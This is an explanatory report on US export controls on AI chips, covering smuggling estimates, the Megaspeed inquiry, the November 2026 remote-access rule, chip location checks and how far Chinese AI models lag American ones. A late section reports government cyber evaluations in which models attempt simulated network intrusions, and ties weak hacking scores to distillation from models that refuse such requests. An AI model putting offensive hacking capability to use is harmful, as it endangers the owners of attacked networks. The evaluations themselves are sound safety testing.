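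After a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, that exporters still needed a licence because the control was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. It also told "bona fide" data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had "until further notice". BIS did not define "bona fide", as Rosenbaum and Levitt point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). There is no public figure for how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during the year of confusion.

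Renting computing capacity stayed lawful for much longer. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which held that supplying computing capacity is not an export. The customer receives results but does not take possession of a chip. Under that reading, a Chinese company barred from buying H100 chips could still lawfully rent thousands of them.

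### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the total from court cases, advertisements and customs records. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) simulated the most likely smuggling routes and forecast that they could carry thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

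Part of CNAS's evidence of chip smuggling came from 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. Sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

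Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the diverted or missing chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, it gives a median estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end of that range roughly matches what prosecutors and journalists have already alleged, so the higher figures depend on inferences about undetected smuggling.

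The inference greatly affects estimates of China's total computing power. Epoch AI puts the documented 300,000 H100-equivalents at about a quarter of what China bought lawfully or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of China's computing power at the low end of the range, a third at the median and more than half at the high end. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts lawful purchases from foreign suppliers at a little over 460,000, so smugglers may well have delivered more than lawful sellers. Still, the median estimate for smuggled chips is only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute.

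Customs records offer a partial check on estimates of chip smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler has reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian officials but not from Chinese ones, who do not enforce American law. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit, though rarely by a factor of six. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the gap would amount to about 80,000 H100s. If the median estimate is right, most smuggled chips took other routes or crossed the border labelled as other goods.

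The trade in smuggled chips is large and fairly open. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee describes how reporters from The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks in 2024, each of which showed evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a 2025 Financial Times report, found sellers advertising banned chips on Chinese social media. One distributor compared the trade to a seafood market and said there was "no shortage".

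Inspections can miss smuggled chips. According to Allen, smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines. In a Texas case, Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling in 2025, and prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The scheme involved at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or several thousand chips, about 1 percent of the median estimate.

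### The Megaspeed inquiry

The largest known inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was an Nvidia partner. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company two years earlier. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that its former chief executive, Alice Huang, helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies breaking the law, and no court has found that it did.

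The US Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Singapore's police began their own investigation in February 2025, over suspected false declarations about server purchases. In May the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took over and opened a criminal investigation, which was still running in November 2026.

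The two sides describe the inspections very differently. Megaspeed says that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia visited its sites over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has called the diversion claims "debunked". But a visit can at best confirm that a server was there that day. By 12 November 2026, Megaspeed was also reviewing its own export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

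Whether Megaspeed broke American law depends largely on facts that an inspector visiting a data centre cannot see. If it sent chips to China, it smuggled them. If a Chinese parent ultimately controlled it, the sales of chips to it needed licences even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia. If it was independent and only rented its chips to Chinese customers, American law at the time allowed this.

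A host state's help with an inquiry may extend only to offences under its own law. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so in its part of the inquiry the police looked for deception under Singaporean law. They found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role in the company. The government has barred her from returning, and The Straits Times reports that investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

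### Chinese computing in Malaysia and elsewhere

Press reports give some idea of how much computing power Chinese companies use abroad:

| Reported deal | Place | Nvidia chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers training a model, 2025 | Malaysia | about 2,400 | about 2,400 |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, 2025 | Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwells | about 5,200 |
| Tencent, 2025 | Japan | about 15,000 Blackwells | about 34,000 |
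| ByteDance, planned in 2026 | Malaysia | about 36,000 Blackwells | about 82,000 |

The Wall Street Journal reported all of these deals except Tencent's, which the Financial Times reported. The engineers in the first deal flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data in their suitcases and rented about 300 servers. ByteDance planned to use its chips through a Southeast Asian cloud company. If all four deals went ahead in full, they would provide about 120,000 H100-equivalents, at least half of what Huawei probably made in 2025.

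The total is very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the computing power that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is close to all the computing power that American cloud companies own and do not rent to American AI developers. It must be too high, because banks, universities and thousands of other customers also use those machines. The lower figure is more plausible, and even that would match Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Cloud companies do not publish these numbers or, apparently, give them to the US government.

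Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, find that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely primarily on Nvidia chips. Some of these are old stock or lawfully acquired H20s. But the companies that need the most computing power have good reason to look for it abroad, where they can use newer chips without the risk of holding smuggled goods.

### A cap for every country

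In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to deal with third countries all at once by publishing the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the destination.

| Group | Examples | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners | Japan, Netherlands, Taiwan, United Kingdom | no licence needed for most purchases |
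| More than 100 other states | Malaysia, United Arab Emirates, India, Poland | about 50,000 H100s per country from 2025 to 2027, plus exceptions |
| Arms-embargoed states and Macau | China, Russia | presumption of denial |

The cap was 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explains that officials would have approved licences by default until a country reached its allocation, then refused them. A government that agreed to American security terms could double its cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the cap.

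Large data-centre companies could also avoid the country caps by meeting security standards, which steered growth toward operators that American officials had vetted. A company from the United States or a close partner could apply for a "universal" authorisation to build almost anywhere, but could place no more than 7 percent of its computing power in any one country outside the top group. A company from a country in the middle group could apply for a "national" authorisation, allowing it up to 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

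The caps were a weak defence against smuggling. They allowed the more than 100 countries in the middle group over 5 million H100s in total, about eight times Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled through 2025. They would have done more to stop any one country from building a huge cluster that a Chinese company might rent or a hostile government might seize. A serious drawback was that the rule also rationed chips to Poland and Switzerland, which few people regarded as smuggling risks.

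Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, and it promised a replacement. On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, an auditor that works for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until the administration submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt expected the finding to have little practical effect because the auditor cannot make BIS enforce anything.

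### Bargains with the Gulf states

The administration then negotiated with individual governments. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to the Gulf, so it could attach terms to each sale. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. The Emirates also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those they built at home.

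G42's share alone would be about 227,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than four times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole UAE over three years without a special authorisation. Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

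These deals offer protection against smuggling because each involves a known buyer and a site too large to hide, and American cloud companies will run much of the capacity themselves. The United States also won concessions in return for access. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

Agreements negotiated separately with each state are weak against remote use. A campus with 100,000 chips could rent a thousand to a Chinese company through an intermediary without moving any of them, and outsiders cannot check for this because the governments have not published the full terms. Separate negotiations also take officials a lot of time. The approach suits two wealthy buyers with a handful of sites better than Southeast Asia, where Malaysia alone has approved 117 data-centre projects.

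### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the promised replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after abandoning that rule. The replacement took effect on 19 November. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule's country caps and adds two controls.

The broader rule concerns how data centres use their chips. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre if it knows the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The operator also needs a licence if it starts to serve such customers after the chips arrive. BIS reviews applications case by case. Data centres that already served these customers must get a licence within 90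 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. That equals about 758 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. All four deals in the table above exceed this threshold. The smallest is about three times the threshold, and ByteDance's is about a hundred times. Computing power below the threshold can still be useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million hours of H800 time, which 758 H800s, with the same TPP per chip as H100s, could deliver in about five months.

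Operators must add up the computing power across "linked" data centres, which share work and data as one system. Unlinked sites apparently count separately, so a Chinese company could rent 700 chips at each of ten such sites. This would be awkward for training a single large model but practical for answering users' requests.

Another gap is an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products a user sees. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these do not pose the same security threat. But ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs one of the world's largest recommender systems, and the same chips can train a language model at night. An operator that rents out whole servers may not be able to tell what its customers run on them.

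The rule also applies to moving chips to or within foreign countries, and a change of use abroad counts as a transfer. It does not appear to cover a Chinese company renting from a data centre inside the United States. The US government can monitor those machines more easily, but it has no general licence requirement for them.

The narrower control applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS regards as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. Advanced chips bound for these countries now need a licence unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft can therefore keep building in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian, Japanese or Chinese competitor has to apply for one. The exemption makes sense if American companies are easier to police, but it also gives them a clear commercial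 advantage.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *AI Diffusion Rule* extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination in the world, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that part. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to Malaysia is therefore still subject to American law. In the new rule, BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

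### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysian data-centre stocks fell after the US AI chip rule, and shares in MN Holdings, a local contractor, dropped by as much as 19 percent the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

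The Malaysian government chose to cooperate partly. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators on 18 November to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also promised to notify all 117 approved projects once Washington explained its requirements. Since July 2025, Malaysia has itself required a permit to re-export American AI chips.

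By 1 December Johari was complaining that his officials could not enforce the American rules because they did not know who was importing the chips. He asked Washington for the names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request is reasonable, because Nvidia and BIS hold the sales and licence records, while Malaysian customs officers see only the servers being shipped. Sharing the names would do the United States little harm, though it might warn a buyer under investigation.

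Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia accepted the rule for American firms but not limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The concession is smaller than it seems, because the five-country licence requirement mostly spares American firms. But the United States can stop Nvidia from selling to a Chinese-owned data centre in Johor without Malaysia's consent. It does need Malaysia's help to find chips that are already there, and Johari's request for names suggests that it may get it.

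Singapore was more guarded. It was still reviewing the rule on 17 November and had agreed to keep talking to Washington about Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

### Could the host states turn to Huawei?

Critics of strict limits, including Nvidia, argue that states denied American chips will buy Chinese ones, and that the United States will lose both sales and influence. This argument depends on Huawei having chips to sell, and so far it has had very few.

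In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project with 3,000 servers based on Huawei's Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the statement within a day or so. In July Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered its older 910B chips, in the low thousands, to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not closed a deal. American pressure may partly explain these setbacks. The week before the Malaysian announcement, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American law.

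Huawei's main problem is supply. It planned to produce about 640,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory has probably kept output below that. The two Gulf licences of November 2025 alone covered about 160,000, a quarter of the plan. If Huawei had tried to replace those chips, Chinese developers, who were already paying rising prices for Ascends, would have lost a quarter of their main domestic supply. Beijing would be unlikely to allow that while telling Chinese companies to rely on domestic processors.

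For now, a refused buyer's realistic alternatives are to buy fewer American chips or to rent computing from an American cloud company. The objection that refusals push buyers towards Chinese suppliers will become stronger if Chinese factories solve their memory and yield problems, because data centres last for decades and customers rarely switch suppliers quickly once they have adapted their software. The objection is also stronger for small buyers than for large ones. Huawei could supply a few thousand chips to a government that wanted an independent system for its ministries, and several governments might accept such an offer.

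### Checking where a chip is

If regulators could locate each chip remotely, they would depend less on host governments and on inspectors, whom smugglers can fool. Under the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds of the request must come from within 500 kilometres. If the server were in Singapore, a reply through fibre from southern China, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 20 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot speed up the reply, so no chip in China could pass for one in Johor unless someone had extracted its key.

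A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because congested networks also cause delays. The regulator therefore needs trusted servers near every large data centre. Owners can also unplug a chip or block its connection. A missing reply is a useful warning, but ordinary failures cause missing replies too. If 5 percent of a million exported chips broke down or went offline each year, officials would have 50,000 chips to investigate. A stolen chip might run in China for months before they traced it.

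Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind. It is optional, and a smuggler would not install it. It was also to be available first for Blackwell chips, so it does little about the hundreds of thousands of older chips already in circulation.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have a location-verification mechanism before export, starting 180 days after the bill became law. Exporters would have to report signs of diversion or tampering. Nvidia has objected that remote controls in hardware create weaknesses that hackers could exploit. This is a stronger argument against a "kill switch" than against the bill's central requirement, because a location check does not need the power to switch a chip off. Tracking also creates diplomatic problems. When China's regulator questioned Nvidia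 in July 2025 about "backdoors" in the H20, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Buyers in the Gulf or India might dislike equipment that reports to a foreign company.

Location checks do not stop renting, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use directly, as it now controls exports. This would give firmer legal support to the November rule, which could restrict rented computing only by controlling the shipment and transfer of chips. The Act could also extend controls to data centres in the United States. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. BIS issued its rule that November under its existing powers, before either bill had become law, and a later administration could use the same powers to withdraw it.

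## Chinese AI models built under the chip controls

Chinese developers have far fewer AI chips than their American competitors, even counting smuggled and rented ones. They have still released several strong models since the controls began, and both critics and defenders of the controls cite these models as evidence for their positions.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024. According to the model's technical report, the final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 57 days, or 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason step by step before answering. DeepSeek later put the cost of this extra training at $294,000. R1 performed nearly as well as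 OpenAI's o1, one of the best models then on sale, and a week after R1's release Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

The $5.6 million excluded earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek noted in its report. It also excluded wages and the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, in servers that cost more than $1 billion. On that estimate, the $5.6 million training run used about 4 percent of their chips. Many commentators compared the cost of this run with the entire budget of an American company, which made DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

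Critics concluded that the controls had failed, or had even taught Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed. He wrote that DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched American models 7 to 10 months older and cost about as much to train as one would expect, given how fast training costs were falling. He argued that developers would spend any savings on better models, so chips would matter more than before.

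V3 is weak evidence for either side. DeepSeek trained it on a chip that the first version of the controls allowed, so the model could not show what the stricter later versions would do.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In December 2026, the best Chinese models clearly trail the best American ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into one index. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that American companies held all top ten places in that index on 8 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points. MiniMax-M4 came twelfth with 47, just ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed by models from Alibaba, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and StepFun.

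Index points are hard to interpret, so several groups also estimate the lag in months, the time since an American model first reached the level of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI uses its own index, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The strongest open-weight models have recently been Chinese.

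| Models compared with the American or closed frontier | Who estimates | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek | 3–6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026, all subjects | CAISI | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026, hacking only | CAISI | about 4 |
| Best open-weight models in 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 on average |
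| Best open-weight models, December 2026 | AISI | 4–7 |

CAISI (2026) represents the chance that model *i* solves task *j* as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI finds the abilities that best fit all the results and puts them on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro has a 10 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 61 percent chance.

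The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement about V4 Pro. On three mathematics tests, it came within about three points of GPT-5.5 because both models had nearly full marks. On a software test that CAISI had never published, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek conceded a lag of 3 to 6 months. CAISI's findings call for some caution because it belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average.

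Moonshot's own results for Kimi K3, which appeared in July 2026, were similarly flattering. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Fable 5, then the leading American model, on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) described alarm in Washington. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5.

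### How the lag has moved

The longest lag between American and Chinese models in Epoch AI's data, 14 months, probably followed the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The shortest was 4 months, about the time between OpenAI's first reasoning models and DeepSeek's R1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted in April 2025 that China would probably match American models within the year, but China did not. In December 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, about what Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored in March. Google's next flagship had already reached 154.

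The estimates for 2026 disagree about whether the gap between Chinese and US models narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests a slightly shorter lag than CAISI found for V4 Pro. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap in October at a record low of about 3 percent. Artificial Analysis's index shows the gap widening from 4 points in January to 18 in December, but the company changed its tests during that period to include harder and less public tasks. On the new index alone, the gap grew from 12 points in late October to 18 six weeks later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released models in those six weeks, so part of the increase may be due to timing.

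The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for models that do not reason step by step. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at the slower pace and about 8 at the faster one.

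### Why a steady lag fits both stories

Both defenders and critics of the controls would expect Chinese models to lag by a steady amount. Defenders can say that Chinese developers would have caught up by now with enough chips. Critics can say that the controls make no difference, because copying takes time and a follower is always some months behind.

Suppose that a model's ability depends only on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose also that each year everyone's computing power triples and the best methods become six times as efficient, so the frontier advances by a factor of 18. A follower that uses the same methods with 1/*r* as much computing power then trails the frontier by 12 × log *r* / log 18 months.

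| Leader's advantage in computing power | Lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 5 times | 7 months |
| 10 times | 10 months |
| 36 times | 15 months |

A fivefold shortage of chips produces a permanent lag of seven months. Having as many chips as the leader but using methods that are 11 months old produces the same lag, so the lag alone is not enough to tell which is the cause. Doubling the shortage to tenfold adds only three months to the lag.

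Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without chip controls, but developers that faced no such controls offer a partial comparison. The French developer Mistral could buy any chip it could afford, but its Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139 scored by DeepSeek's R1, released four months earlier. Chip controls are clearly not the only reason a developer falls behind.

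Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the Chinese shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese companies would therefore have trailed in computing power even without export controls. The gap would have been smaller, though, because they tried to order more than $35 billion of a single Nvidia card this year.

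Comparing Chinese developers with each other suggests that chips alone don't decide who leads. Huxiu cites an estimate that ByteDance's main AI team has about seven times DeepSeek's computing power. Yet the top two Chinese models in December came from start-ups, not the internet giants, and Tencent's model ranked outside the world's top twenty. The comparison is rough because the giants also have to run their models for many more users.

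The best test of whether the controls constrain Chinese developers is timing. If they do, the gap should grow a year or two after each tightening, as the developers' old chips wear out and their rivals install newer ones. It should also grow most on tasks that need a lot of computing power. Results from late 2026 partly fit this pattern. On a test of autonomous research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent. However, Flash is DeepSeek's lighter line, and a few months of data cannot establish a trend. The evidence does not support an estimate in months of the controls' effect, but they have probably lengthened a lag that differences in money and experience would have caused anyway.

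### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from less computing power. DeepSeek's V3 is a good example. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth of its estimate for GPT-4, yet the March 2025 version of V3 scored ten points higher than GPT-4. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are quicker to process. Chan told the US House committee on China in April 2026 that American developers pursue such savings too, but that the savings are more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

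Falling prices partly reflect the same progress. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a buyer with a tenth of the budget can afford the same performance about 11 months later. The rate varies greatly between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual declines of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another. Better chips and price competition also lower these costs, so algorithms explain only part of the decline.

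Training methods that need less compute quickly weaken controls meant to keep a country below a fixed level of AI ability, but not necessarily controls meant to preserve a lead, because the leaders use the same methods on more chips. The leaders can also find new methods sooner, since researchers have to test ideas by training many models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that algorithmic progress has recently done more to improve models than computing power has, and that most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

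The figure of 10²⁶ operations is awkward for supporters of the controls. About 32,000 H100s could perform that many in three months at 40 percent of their rated speed, and China has many times that number of chips. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, so it had little reason to understate what a frontier model needs. If the figure is right, the controls limit how many experiments a large Chinese company can run before training such a model and how many users it can serve afterwards, but they do not stop it from carrying out one such training run.

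### What Chinese developers say about chips

Chinese developers have complained of chip shortages for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. In its paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge to its smaller training run. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because chip supply was limited.

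In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

Chinese engineers' complaints about chips are consistent with the prices Chinese companies have been willing to pay for Nvidia's hardware. A company that hopes to attract investors also has little to gain from advertising a weakness, though engineers may blame chips for other failings. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this.

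### Training on American models' answers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies commonly use it to train small models from their own large ones. American developers forbid customers from building competing models this way, and accuse Chinese developers of doing so on a large scale.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Chan notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns. All three accusers rely on their own records and compete with the companies they accuse. DeepSeek has denied deliberately copying OpenAI's answers for V3, but acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained some.

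Copying on this scale cannot replace ordinary training. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text), 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion used to train V3. Distillation is more useful in the last stages of training, when a developer needs good examples to teach a model to reason or use software. At that point it could reduce the number of experiments a follower has to run, and therefore the number of chips it needs.

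Distillation may also leave gaps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it could explain why K3 did badly at hacking. American models often refuse hacking requests, so there would be fewer answers to copy. If that was the cause, Moonshot soon got around it. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro took over a small simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for Anthropic's closely guarded Claude Mythos 5. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. Neither broke into the hardest network, though two OpenAI models had done so. None of the networks had anyone defending it.

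Distillation also complicates the debate over the lag, because a developer that trains on the leading model's answers will stay a few months behind almost regardless of how many chips it has. China's apparent resistance to chip controls may therefore depend partly on access to American models, which would have to be restricted separately.

### Uses that need many chips

Serving a popular model takes far more chips than storing it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which occupy 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, so ten H200s can hold one copy. A company with hundreds of millions of users needs thousands of copies running at once, and each request occupies the chips for longer when the model reasons more before it answers.

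In April 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. By December at least some Chinese models had lost that advantage. Huxiu reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57. Scarce chips would raise prices, but a model that needs more steps to finish a task also costs more, and these figures do not separate the two effects.

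A chip shortage may do the most harm in AI research. Huxiu cites a forecast by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic would each control computing power equal to 1.8 million Nvidia B300s by the end of 2026, at least 36 times as much as DeepSeek. Both companies increasingly use their computing power to run AI agents that do research. The share of Anthropic's model development led by Claude under human supervision rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. If agents speed up research in proportion to how many a company can run, a lead in chips also becomes a lead in methods, and the gap could grow faster than it has so far. The evidence for this is still thin. OpenAI's researchers each ran 1.68 times as many experiments as in 2025, a useful but not dramatic gain.

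### What the Chinese military buys

Many military systems need few chips. A drone that recognises vehicles runs a small model on one processor. To summarise reports, a headquarters can download an open-weight language model and run it on a server or two. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

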